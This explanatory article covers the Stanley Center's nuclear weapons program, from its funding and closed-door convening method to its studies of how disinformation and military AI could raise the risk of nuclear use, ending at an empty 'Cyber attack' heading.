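# The Stanley Center's Nuclear Weapons Program and Its Work on Technology Risk

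## The Stanley Center and its nuclear weapons work before 2017

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a private operating foundation in Muscatine, Iowa, that works on climate change, nuclear weapons, and mass violence and atrocities. C. Maxwell Stanley, an engineer who had built two companies in Muscatine, founded it with his wife Elizabeth in 1956. It was called the Stanley Foundation until 2019. Its nuclear program mostly holds private meetings where officials and experts discuss how to keep states from using nuclear weapons, and it publishes summaries and commissioned papers. Since 2017 part of that work has concerned social media, disinformation, cyber attack and artificial intelligence, but the organization developed its way of working in earlier debates about treaties, arsenals and bomb material.

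The founders strongly influenced those habits. Mark Seaman, the center's communications director, says in *Make it Muscatine*, a local profile by Discover Muscatine, that the couple believed in dialogue, both between governments at the United Nations and between individuals. *Stanley Center for Peace and Security*, a profile on the conservative watchdog site InfluenceWatch, places Max Stanley in the world federalist movement, which wanted a world government strong enough to keep the peace. The center dates its work for nuclear disarmament to 1956.

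### Legal form and money

When the name changed, the center's president, Keith Porter, told the radio station WVIK that the word "foundation" had misled people into thinking the center just gave out grants. Most private foundations do just give out grants, but a private operating foundation, as the IRS (the US tax agency) defines it, devotes most of its resources to its own charitable work. The Council on Foundations' *Understanding Private Operating Foundations* gives the example of a museum funded by one or a few donors.

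To qualify, a foundation takes the smaller of two figures, its adjusted net income and its minimum investment return, and must spend 85 percent or more of that amount directly on its own activities. It must also pass one of three other tests, based on its assets, its endowment or its sources of support, according to the IRS. A foundation that qualifies is exempt from the excise tax that other private foundations owe when they distribute too little.

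The foundation's 2016 filing, which Siviq's *The Stanley Foundation DBA* reproduces, lists adjusted net income of $3.39 million and a minimum investment return of $5.27 million, so the test required about $2.9 million of direct spending. The foundation spent $4.42 million on its charitable purposes. About $1.8 million of that went to staff pay and benefits, and $762,384 went to travel, conferences and meetings. The foundation paid no grants and received no contributions. About a tenth of its assets, at market value, was stock in HNI, the office-furniture company that Max Stanley helped start.

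The organization has grown since. ProPublica's *The Stanley Foundation*, a collection of the tax filings, lists charitable spending of $6.71 million and assets of $132 million in 2023. Outside donors gave $200 that year. The Stanley Center's *Just*, a disclosure page about its workplace, lists 27 employees. These figures cover the whole organization, so the nuclear program is a good deal smaller. The no-grants rule has minor exceptions. GrantExec's *The Stanley Foundation Dba Stanley Center For Peace And Security* lists 27 gifts totaling $79,087, from a filing whose assets match those of 2022.

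Research institutes run their own projects, as the Stanley Center does, but they usually have to raise the money for them. The Stimson Center in Washington took in $14.9 million in 2024 and held assets of only $15 million, according to ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center*. Such institutes rely on grants. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave Stimson $550,000 in 2016 for two years of work on nuclear dangers in South Asia. The Stanley Center has no such funder to satisfy, so it can stay with an unfashionable subject for years, but few people outside its board are in a position to tell it that a line of work has failed. Relatives of the founders have sat on that board from the start. The founders' daughter Jane Stephenson, the last surviving member of the original board, died in April 2026, according to a memorial by the Stanley Center (2026).

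### The terms of nuclear policy

Six terms recur throughout the program's work.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | Agreed limits on the number, type, deployment or use of weapons | New START, the 2010 treaty that capped US and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each |
| Nonproliferation | Efforts to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons | The 2015 agreement with Iran, which exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear program for relief from sanctions |
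| Nuclear risk reduction | Practical steps that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals | The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Crisis stability | A condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or feels pressed to do so | Both sides have missile submarines that the other cannot find, so a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation |
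| Inadvertent escalation | A conflict growing more severe through steps whose authors did not intend or foresee that result | A state bombs a radar to protect its aircraft; the radar also warns of nuclear attack, and the enemy concludes that one is coming |
| Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) | The people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders | A satellite detects a launch, officers judge whether the alarm is real, and a president's order travels to a submarine crew |

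A measure can serve one of the aims behind these terms without serving the others. A treaty may reduce warheads but leave each side with vulnerable missiles that it would rather fire than lose. A hotline might prevent a war without removing any weapons. Nuclear security, which took up much of the foundation's attention before 2017, means guarding bomb-usable material and nuclear sites against theft and sabotage, a narrower meaning than the term suggests.

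### Convening as a method

The foundation's annual Strategy for Peace Conference, which InfluenceWatch dates to 1960, consists of separate roundtables, each on a single policy question. The organizers choose the question and invite a small group of officials, former officials, academics and advocates. Afterwards the organizers, or a rapporteur working with them, write a summary, which the participants do not sign.

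The foundation's Policy Lab on Nuclear Security, a two-day meeting in September 2016, worked on similar terms. Turpen (2016), who facilitated it, states in *Risks and Fragmentation* that neither her interviewees nor the participants reviewed or approved her text, and that readers should not assume they agree with it. Participants came as individuals and did not represent their governments or employers. Without such rules, officials who had to clear every sentence at home would mostly repeat existing policy, and a text that thirty people had to approve would lose its interesting points.

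The drawback is that readers often cannot tell how many people held a view, or on what grounds. In Turpen's report, for example, one expert guessed that only about 10 percent of the "sherpas", the officials who had prepared the Nuclear Security Summits, would turn up in the group meant to carry on the summits' work. The guess may have been a good one, but the report gives no name or source for it, so readers cannot check it.

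A convening of this kind is decent evidence of what a set of informed people were worried about at the time and where they disagreed. It can also produce proposals and introduce people who would not otherwise meet. But it does not establish that a danger is large, that one thing causes another, or that a remedy works. Agreement among the participants is weak support for any of these claims, because the organizers chose who attended. This limit matters a good deal for the later papers on technology, many of which describe hypothetical ways a crisis could go wrong.

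### The 2016 Policy Lab

In 2016 the foundation was looking for where an organization of its size could still make a difference. Its staff reviewed its past work, and in July it commissioned an outside assessment from Elizabeth Turpen, a consultant who had worked on nonproliferation for Senator Pete Domenici. Between July 18 and August 12, Turpen interviewed 16 people, including the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, Jon Wolfsthal of the National Security Council, and program officers from the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, two of the field's main funders.

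The lab followed on September 13 and 14 in St. Michaels, Maryland. Turpen mentions more than two dozen outside experts, but the annex lists 20, along with 11 of the foundation's staff and board members. The report, which appeared in December, blends the interviews with the discussion, so readers can seldom tell which one a point came from.

Turpen lists seven risks but does not rank them, because the experts, who tended to put their own specialties first, could not agree on an order. But she reports a "loose consensus" on the gravest dangers: failure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), stalled progress on nuclear security, and the deliberate or accidental use of a weapon as crisis stability declined and proliferation risks grew.

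Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, and in return the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. By 2016 many governments had lost patience with the nuclear powers over disarmament, and a movement that stressed the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons was pressing for an outright ban. The experts expected a ban to damage the NPT and leave the nuclear powers' policies unchanged. One caveat is that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the best-known group behind the ban, appears on neither of the report's lists of contributors.

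Arms control and technical cooperation between the United States and Russia had stopped altogether while both countries were modernizing their forces. Turpen adds that traditional arms control no longer covered much of what affected crisis stability.

She places the highest risk of nuclear use in South Asia. Pakistan was building short-range nuclear weapons for the battlefield and including them in its war plans. Such weapons may have to be kept near the front, with warheads attached and local commanders in control, which makes loss of control or accidental use more likely. Former commanders with experience of nuclear programs conceded that command arrangements had not kept up. India was arming with China in mind, so a deal between India and Pakistan alone would not have been enough. This account is plausible, and its mechanism is the clearest in the report, but none of the lab's participants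 lists an affiliation with an Indian or Pakistani institution.

North Korea's weapons program was advancing, and some experts feared that American allies in the region would start considering nuclear weapons of their own. The experts considered the Iran agreement the most likely point of failure in the nonproliferation system. Nuclear security was a concern because the summits on it, held from 2010 to 2016, had ended and had dealt only with civilian material. Military stocks made up about 85 percent of the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The seventh risk was emerging technology.

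### Advice to advocates

Turpen's main complaint is that the dangers were enormous and the available remedies were small. To save the NPT, experts proposed unofficial talks between supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament. For US-Russian relations, they proposed a dialogue among officials and non-officials aimed at extending New START. On South Asia, they suggested beginning with India, whose program outsiders knew less well, by bringing in young scholars and setting up scientific exchanges on food, water and climate. Trust built this way might later carry over to military subjects. On nuclear security, they wanted to move the summit agenda to the G-20 and find commercial incentives, such as lower insurance premiums for operators with good security records.

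The advice on Iran shows the weakness of this approach. Experts thought influencing American opinion was the most practical strategy, because domestic politics seemed easier to control. They proposed trips to Vienna for members of Congress to meet international inspectors, training for journalists, and a team of experts to answer misleading claims quickly. They were right that American politics could undo the agreement. But the decision to withdraw, in May 2018, was President Trump's, and a better-informed Congress might well have made no difference.

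Some of the most useful advice is about which areas advocates should avoid. Turpen compares nongovernmental groups to children in a soccer game who all run to the ball. US-Russian arms control was urgent but already crowded, and new ideas there tended to fizzle out. One expert described the people in it as "two clusters of eight-year-olds who will not attend the same meeting." Fewer groups were working on what would follow the Iran agreement, or on the International Atomic Energy Agency as a whole. Because the foundation convenes people, bringing together groups that do not talk to each other is an obvious opportunity for it.

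### Technology in the Turpen report

One such gap was between the nuclear field and the technology industry. Turpen gives three reasons to count emerging technologies as a strategic risk: no agreed rules governed their use, their arrival in warfare could make nuclear use more likely, and they could help new states build nuclear weapons or existing nuclear powers build more and better ones.

The third of these is the most concrete. Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, could speed up the modernization of an arsenal and upset a balance between rivals. Laser enrichment, a way of concentrating the uranium isotope that bombs need, could make a weapons program easier to start. Turpen says much less about artificial intelligence and drones. She writes that their use "has unknown implications in the nuclear dynamic" and recommends talks among the five recognized nuclear powers "and beyond". She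 does not describe how an algorithm or a drone could lead to a nuclear launch, and her examples do not include cyber attack.

In a separate passage on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, she explains why the discussion had got no further. Companies now led in developing technologies that had once belonged to governments, and they were looking for lessons from fields with experience of dangerous science. Nuclear experts were also interested but often lacked the technical knowledge to work out the consequences. The contributors to her own report fit this description. They came from universities, policy institutes, governments and foundations, and none lists a technology company as an employer. She proposed forums where private companies and officials could talk, which were the foundation's specialty, with outside groups commissioning the research.

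Turpen also mentions social media when discussing public awareness and the training of journalists. She complains that "180-character" news on Twitter (the limit was then 140) was dumbing down international discussion of nuclear issues. Her concern is that the public will be badly informed, and her remedy is to give journalists credible material they can digest. She does not suggest that a false post might reach a leader in the middle of a crisis.

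The foundation was already paying somewhat more attention to technology than its consultant was. On the report's last page, it describes its aim for nuclear weapons as avoiding their use "in an era of rapid technological development", and in 2017 it convened a roundtable on social media and nuclear crises.

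## 2017 to 2020: social media and disinformation in a nuclear crisis

The roundtable grew out of a conversation at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in the spring or summer of 2017, when President Trump was threatening North Korea on Twitter over its nuclear program. Three people wondered whether a tweet could start a nuclear war: Benjamin Loehrke, a program officer at the Stanley Foundation; Herbert Lin, who studied cyber policy at CISAC; and Harold Trinkunas, CISAC's deputy director. Loehrke described the conversation in an interview with Movroydis.

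On August 11, 2017, Trump tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded" if North Korea acted unwisely. *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information Ecosystem* (Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, 2020) cites a July 2017 poll in which 74 percent of Americans were concerned about full-scale war with North Korea. Terrill writes in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem* that nuclear experts shared the fear but did not understand the problem well.

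In October the three men chaired a roundtable, "Three Tweets to Midnight", at the foundation's Strategy for Peace Conference in Virginia. Most of the 19 other participants were political scientists, but they also included the psychologist Paul Slovic and a few researchers who tracked online manipulation. None of the 19 listed a social media company as an employer, so the gap Turpen had noticed a year earlier between the nuclear field and the technology industry remained.

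The Stanley Foundation's short memo *Three Tweets to Midnight* appeared in November 2017. A longer summary by the chairs and their rapporteur, Danielle Jablanski, followed in early 2018. As usual, the participants did not review or approve it. The foundation then commissioned papers with CISAC and the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. About forty experts discussed the papers at Hoover in September 2018. Hoover Institution Press published the resulting book, also titled *Three Tweets to Midnight*, in 2020, with ten chapters by 14 authors.

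### How false information could reach a nuclear decision

Loehrke told Movroydis that the organizers went into the first workshop thinking about a single misread tweet and came away thinking about the whole "information ecosystem", meaning the sources, channels, producers and audiences through which information moves in a society. The Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight*, the longer summary, describes how changes in that system might contribute to nuclear use.

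The argument starts from the premise that anyone can post a false claim instantly and almost for free, while checking it takes time and money. By the time a correction appears, the claim may have spread through networks of people who trust each other and come to seem credible. Bots (automated accounts) can repeat it many times. Trinkunas and colleagues add that an influence operation may cost millions of dollars but need not cost hundreds of millions, and that the victims have rarely retaliated.

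The organizers expect false claims to do most of their damage early, during the days, weeks or years in which a leader and a few close advisers form their view of the adversary, which the claims may distort. If they already believe the other side is planning an attack, they will probably interpret an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for it.

Stress makes the picture harder to correct. The Stanley Foundation draws on older research about crises, which found that leaders under stress notice less, resist information that contradicts their beliefs, consider fewer options and rely more on intuition. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people who think they are losing tend to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

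Backing down also becomes harder. A leader who drops a public threat loses face, and may lose more if supporters are calling for war online. Kelly Greenhill, a political scientist who wrote a chapter on rumors for the book, observes that unverified stories appeal to leaders because they rouse the public and signal resolve. But the stories also alarm the public on the other side, according to Trinkunas and colleagues' summary of the chapter, and the adversary may then have to escalate or look weak.

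A Russian land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and much of that time goes to detecting the launch, checking the warning and briefing the leader. In some scenarios, according to the Stanley Foundation, the leader would have four minutes or less to make the final decision. That is too little time to investigate a rumor, so the beliefs the leader held before the crisis would matter a great deal.

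Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. Lying plainly takes less effort than checking, and decades of research support the claim that stress affects judgment. But the organizers did not know whether online falsehoods change what a head of state believes, or whether an online campaign can push a leader towards war, and they listed both as questions for future research. Without those two effects, social media would be a nuisance in a nuclear crisis but hardly a cause of nuclear war.

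### A fake threat and a hacked news agency

The closest real example dates from December 2016, when a false news story reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently believed it and replied on Twitter, "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too."

The episode contained all of the early part of the mechanism. Somebody invented a threat at almost no cost, nobody stopped it before it reached a senior official, and he publicly answered with a nuclear threat of his own. The later part was missing, because Israel and Pakistan were not in a crisis, nobody had to decide anything within minutes, and Asif could not have ordered a launch by himself. The episode is therefore good evidence that a minister can fall for a fake story, but much weaker evidence that the mistake would survive a meeting with generals and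 intelligence officers. It would have been far more dangerous during a war with India, which would have had reason to take the threat seriously and little time to ask what the minister meant.

Governments did act in the Qatar case of May 2017. Hackers reportedly broke into the Qatar News Agency and planted inflammatory statements under the emir's name. The cyber attack targeted a news service and worked by misleading its readers. Bots probably amplified the outcry. Qatari officials denied the statements, but neighboring states, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, still cut diplomatic ties and blocked air and land travel.

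The Stanley Foundation wrote that disinformation "sparked" this crisis. Trinkunas gave a different order of events when he described it to Movroydis in 2020. In his account, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates imposed a blockade and then used Twitter to make Qatar look like the aggressor. The disinformation would then have justified a rupture these governments already wanted, rather than caused it. This version is at least as plausible, since they had been quarreling with Qatar for years, and it makes the case much less alarming as a precedent for accidental war.

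### Openness as a help and a danger

The organizers also saw ways the new media could calm a crisis. One participant described using live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile while it was still in the air. Bellingcat, a network of online investigators, had rebutted false stories about the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine and about chemical weapons in Syria. Other analysts used satellite images and 3D models to study North Korea's weapons. The Stanley Foundation concedes that intelligence agencies can do all this better. But public findings make it harder for governments to keep secrets, and a government that cannot hide its preparations for an attack may become more cautious.

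Diplomacy might benefit too, because officials can keep in touch with foreign counterparts more easily, which creates more back channels. One participant argued that the parties to the 2015 Iran agreement had tacitly coordinated their public messages so that each had political room to sign.

The book's opening chapter, however, treats the same openness as a danger. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with today's media. Bellingcat finds the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite images on October 12, four days before President Kennedy actually learned of them, and the pictures go viral. The report is accurate, but it deprives Kennedy of the days of private deliberation that preceded his speech to the nation. Trolls cast doubt on the pictures, and disgruntled Pentagon officials leak the invasion plan that Kennedy has rejected.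 Under this pressure, he may no longer be free to choose which of Premier Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped to end the real crisis.

The chapter's framework begins by criticizing deterrence theory, much of which assumes that a rational leader will not attack if the expected retaliation outweighs the gain. Jablanski and colleagues contrast this assumption with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Social media companies earn money by holding attention, largely by provoking emotion, so their products may favor fast thinking. The chapter also draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in the 1980s that deterrence often fails because leaders misjudge each other's intentions and capabilities. Jablanski and colleagues argue that more information, which ought to reduce such errors, also gives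 adversaries a cheap way to manipulate what leaders and publics perceive, and that an overloaded leader may either freeze or act rashly.

The Cuban story makes the argument easy to grasp, but it is weak evidence because its authors chose every event in it. They could equally have let Kennedy and Khrushchev exchange instant private messages instead of diplomatic messages that took hours to arrive. They admit that the psychological findings are "suggestive, but not dispositive" about public opinion, because social media may simply reveal views people already hold.

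### The psychology of mass killing

Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, ask why a leader might order a nuclear attack despite the deaths it would cause. Part of their answer is psychic numbing. If every life has equal value, the value of saving lives should rise in proportion to their number. In experiments, people's concern rises steeply for the first life and then levels off, so 88 deaths feel about as bad as 87. Sometimes concern even falls as the number grows.

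Decision makers also find it hard to weigh national security against foreign lives because the two have no common unit, so they often pursue security, which is easier to justify, and hardly think about the lives. Tribal feeling makes this easier by leading them to see the enemy as less than human.

Between 1955 and 1961, as hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs in the American war plan, the expected death toll rose from about 15 million to more than 200 million. Slovic and Lin quote the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who says nobody had made a new judgment that so many deaths were necessary. The public may not be much of a restraint either. In a survey about a hypothetical war with Iran, nearly 60 percent of Americans put protecting US troops and achieving US war aims ahead of the lives of foreign civilians, even when this meant deliberately killing millions.

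The claims about social media come late in the argument and have much less support. Slovic and Lin reason that short messages, vivid images and constant use encourage fast thinking, and that a leader who is an active user is as exposed to this as anyone else. They infer this from the features of the medium and cite no experiment in which social media made people more willing to use force. Trinkunas and colleagues acknowledge that there are still few academic studies of the link, and they mention contrary research in which people think more slowly when the stakes are high and personal.

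Slow thinking evidently does not prevent numbness, since staff officers with plenty of time wrote the war plans of 1961. Slovic and Lin recognize that deliberation can also go wrong, so they want exercises that involve the real decision makers and an adviser whose job is to describe the human consequences. Their example is Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game that used actual war plans and ended in global nuclear war. The Reagan administration's nuclear rhetoric became noticeably milder afterwards.

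They also describe a danger in the opposite direction, that crews who read on their phones that officials were arguing over a nuclear strike might refuse to carry out the order. An adversary who hoped for this would have a reason to spread doubt among them, which could weaken deterrence.

### Whether leaders are harder to fool

Disinformation can fool the people in charge as well as the public, and the book gives an example from the 2017 British election. Officials in the Labour Party preferred more moderate messages than those of their leader, Jeremy Corbyn. As Trinkunas explained to Movroydis, they aimed Facebook advertisements with Corbyn's messages so narrowly that only he, his aides and left-wing activists saw them, and these people assumed that voters were seeing them too. The deception had to reach only a few dozen people, though it was carried out by Corbyn's own staff, who knew exactly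 whom to target.

In *Bum Dope, Blowback, and the Bomb* (2020), the nuclear weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis makes the broader case, borrowing the term "blowback" for propaganda that ends up persuading the elites who spread it. His historical example is Yuri Andropov, who as head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, became convinced that the United States was planning a nuclear first strike and set up an operation to look for signs of one. Officers abroad did not dare to disagree and sent fabricated reports that confirmed his fears. Andropov then became the Soviet leader and was in power during the war scare of 1983.

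Lewis's main modern case began in August 2016, when an anonymous questioner at a public forum asked a former Romanian president whether American nuclear weapons were moving from Turkey to Romania. A newspaper reported the exchange. A small news site then claimed the transfer was under way, citing two unnamed sources, and the Russian outlet Sputnik published at least four stories about it within days. The supposed destination, Deveselu, was a missile defense site with no aircraft to carry the bombs or facilities to store them. Lewis calls the evidence of Russian involvement circumstantial.

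Lewis then asks whether Russian leaders believe the larger claim behind the rumor, that the United States could secretly turn its missile defenses into nuclear launchers. Russian negotiators had insisted on a clause about such conversions in the New START treaty, and President Putin has repeated the charge for years. Lewis thinks Putin may well believe it but says there is no way to know. The book's opening chapter, however, states as fact that Russian negotiators came to believe it.

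Lewis thinks Americans have a similar belief, that Russia plans to "escalate to de-escalate" by using a few nuclear weapons early to frighten NATO into a settlement. He considers the evidence thin. Yet in 2018 the Pentagon proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, partly in response to this supposed doctrine. Russian radar operators might then have to judge a single incoming missile, much as they did in 1995, when they mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American attack. Relations with Washington were good at the time, and President Yeltsin waited rather than retaliate.

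This is the book's most convincing account of how false beliefs take hold among leaders, but social media play only a small role in it. Andropov's case predates social media, and the Romanian rumor depended on a newspaper, a news site and state media before it spread online. In each of Lewis's cases, a hierarchy rewards people for agreeing, and that problem would remain without social media.

### Remedies

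Trinkunas and colleagues end the book with four proposals, though they concede that useful countermeasures are hard to imagine while the problem is so poorly understood.

- **Social media companies:** Governments could regulate the business model, since the First Amendment limits regulation of speech in the United States. Rules might require platforms to show where content comes from.
- **Time:** The United States could stop planning to launch its land-based missiles on warning of an attack, scrap the missiles in silos or make them mobile. A president would then have less reason to fire before the silos were hit.
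- **Authority:** More than one person could have to agree to a launch. One existing proposal would require the defense secretary to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal.
- **Advice:** Specialists in information warfare could sit close to senior leaders and help them judge what arrives from outside official channels.

Longer decision times and shared authority are good ideas even if social media make no difference, since false alarms and impulsive leaders are much older problems. But these measures take effect at the moment of launch, and the organizers expected false information to do its main damage earlier. Requiring a second person to approve a launch gives little protection if everyone involved has believed the same false story for years. The advisory teams better fit the problem the organizers described, but they depend on a leader wanting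 them. Lin told Movroydis that leaders must be willing to pay attention to properly vetted information.

### The case that strategy matters more

Ben O'Loughlin, a scholar of political communication who attended the 2017 roundtable, doubted the premise. *Nuclear Policy Remains a Strategic Decision, Despite Tactical Tail-Twisting on Twitter*, which he wrote the following month, compares the alarm about social media to the "CNN effect" of the 1990s, the fear that live television pictures would drive governments into foreign wars. Researchers largely debunked that idea. Troops were often on their way weeks before the cameras, and some leaders used the pictures as an excuse for what they had already decided to do. The Saudi and Emirati treatment of Qatar may be another case of leaders using the media as an excuse.

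He notes that Russian posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election but made up only 0.004 percent of the content in those users' feeds. Polarization in the United States had grown most among people over 75, who use the internet least. He cites the Iran agreement as proof that governments with a clear strategy can use social media to advance it. O'Loughlin (2020) goes further in the book, arguing that the new ecosystem will not substantially change public opinion in a nuclear standoff.

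The book's largest dataset does little to refute him. Jablanski and colleagues report that Kate Starbird, who studies online rumors, mapped about 1.35 million tweets about NATO and found pro-Russian accounts mixing with the alliance's critics on both the left and the right. Her maps show who repeated whom, but they cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed.

O'Loughlin's argument is strongest against the idea that an angry public will force a leader to act. It is weaker against the danger that leaders themselves will be misled, and he accepts that a leader who follows social media constantly could fall back on cognitive biases. The organizers wrote that their summary "raises more questions than it answers", and noted that no leader had yet faced a high-stakes crisis in this media environment. Without such a case to study, they and O'Loughlin disagreed more about how much to worry than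 about the evidence.

A harder test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. False reports spread widely. Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that had not happened. An AI-made video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian outlets ran it as news. Shortly after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper.

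Dar's mistake supports Lewis, since a foreign minister has a whole ministry to check such things. But it came too late to affect the fighting. The two governments agreed to stop on the fourth day, while many people on both sides were celebrating victories that had not happened. This fits O'Loughlin's view that public excitement does not dictate strategy. None of these fakes is known to have led either government to order a strike, though the organizers' mechanism would have had more time to work in a longer war.

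## 2019 to 2020: military AI and cyber attack on nuclear command systems

In 2019 the Stanley Center turned from social media's influence on what leaders believe to the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. That August, with funding from the Swiss government, it held a two-day workshop on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stimson Center. *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains a summary of the workshop, an introduction, and commissioned papers from American, Russian and Chinese perspectives. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published it in June 2020, though it carries the workshop's date.

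Technology companies, largely missing from the 2016 and 2017 meetings, took part alongside governments, universities and research institutes.

Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center wrote the summary. Participants agreed that the risks were real but did not justify alarmism, that governments and companies should develop safe practices for testing and deploying military AI, and that engineers and officials should learn more about each other's work. A more specific recommendation was to include companies in the committees that review new weapons.

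Participants disagreed about whether existing international law could cover every military use of AI. They also debated whether anyone could use AI effectively to hack or corrupt command systems, including those that warn of nuclear attack. This was probably the most important question of the two days for a nuclear weapons program, but Sisson records no answer.

### How AI could lead to nuclear use

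Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote the introduction to the papers. She describes three ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

One concern is that AI could make states fear for their hidden nuclear forces. A counterforce strike targets an enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. States deter such a strike with a second-strike capability, meaning enough weapons that would survive to retaliate, such as those on hidden submarines. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, imagines fleets of unmanned vessels that track submarines across the oceans, and precise low-yield weapons that destroy command posts. Spindel adds that the belief that AI could make this possible is already destabilizing, whether or not it does.

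Kozyulin's account of missile defense gives this some support. Russian officers said repeatedly that American missile defenses did not threaten their deterrent, but their doubts grew as the defenses improved, and Russia sped up its work on hypersonic missiles. He also describes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a bomb of up to 100 megatons, as the kind of weapon a state builds when it cannot keep up directly. So a feared capability can drive an arms race well before it works, though a first strike would be a much larger step.

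That step is Spindel's next pathway. Governments want their nuclear weapons to fire whenever ordered and never otherwise. If a government thinks its submarines will soon be visible or its command network hacked, it may decide to use its weapons while it still can. This logic is familiar from the Cold War, but it holds only if a leader considers the possible loss of the arsenal worse than the retaliation a first strike would almost certainly bring. A frightened government could take less drastic steps, such as raising its alert level or predelegating (giving launch authority in advance to lower commanders or a machine). Spindel mentions both and warns that predelegation makes accidental use more likely.

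Her last pathway is accidents with systems that states deploy too early. In the American paper, *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Paul Scharre (2019) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, warns of a "race to the bottom on safety", in which militaries cut testing short to field a system before their rivals do. Testing is difficult even without a race. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, but a military cannot test its software in real wartime conditions before a war begins.

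Scharre's example of speed comes from finance. In 2012, a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the company's total assets. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Nobody can halt a war that way, so Scharre wants states to build limits into their own systems.

An automated system can do the wrong thing even when it works perfectly. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders decided that they would attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but when the Soviets did so, the leaders changed their minds. A machine with the earlier instruction would have carried it out. This is the best argument against predelegation in the three papers, because it applies even if the software is reliable.

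The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) contains almost nothing about nuclear weapons. It covers robots, "flash wars" between autonomous weapons, ethics and law, but not nuclear command or early warning. Spindel nevertheless writes that "the authors" agree that machines should not make launch decisions and that AI shows promise in early warning. At most two of the three papers could support those statements.

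The papers also differ on remedies. Scharre emphasizes what each state can do alone, by testing its systems and keeping people in control of them. Kozyulin wants states to exchange data on their unmanned weapons, as European states already do for some conventional arms under the Vienna Document. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association thinks the major powers are unlikely to agree on limits for algorithms while their relations are so poor.

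### Early warning and the 1983 false alarm

The main argument for AI in early warning is that sorting data faster would give leaders more time to think. A nuclear missile could arrive in as little as eight minutes, according to Spindel. The software might also detect oddities that a tired officer would miss. Scharre suggests that states might not attempt a surprise attack if they knew it would always be detected.

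But Scharre doubts that anyone could build such a system. No surprise nuclear attack has ever happened, so there are no examples for software to learn from. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with Operation RYaN, Andropov's search for signs of an American first strike. Its indicators included the level of blood in blood banks. Spindel summarizes Scharre as saying that AI could give accurate warnings "rather than causing false alarms", and leaves out most of his doubts.

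Spindel and Scharre both discuss the night in September 1983 when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles were far too few for the start of a nuclear war and reported a malfunction. Spindel thinks an AI system might have flagged the same anomaly. Scharre worries that operators would be more inclined to believe a more complex and less transparent system.

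Petrov was right to be suspicious regardless of how good his satellites were, because almost any detector of a very rare event will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a real attack comes on average once in 100 years, or about one day in 36,500. A detector gives one verdict a day. It catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one peaceful day in 1,000. If p is the chance of an attack on a given day, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is real is

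dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Over a century, this detector produces about 36 false alarms and at most one real alarm, so an alarm has less than a 3 percent chance of being real.

| Illustrative system | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| The detector described above | About 36 | 2.6% |
| The same detector with a tenth of the false alarms | About 4 | 21% |
| Two such detectors that fail independently and must agree | About 0.04 | 96% |

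Even a detector ten times better would still produce mostly false alarms. Adding a second, independent detector helps far more, so it makes sense to check satellites against ground radar. But the benefit depends on the two failing for different reasons. If the same software interpreted both sets of data, one error could produce two matching alarms. Workshop participants made a related point when they noted that connecting several AI systems could make malfunctions in command and control harder to identify.

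The answer also depends heavily on p, which no sensor can measure. If leaders believe that the chance of an attack today is one in 100 because they are in a severe crisis, they would calculate that the first detector's alarm is 91 percent likely to be real. They would be right to take it much more seriously, provided that their belief about the crisis was correct. If disinformation had convinced them that an attack was coming, a false alarm would look real.

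### Cyber attack

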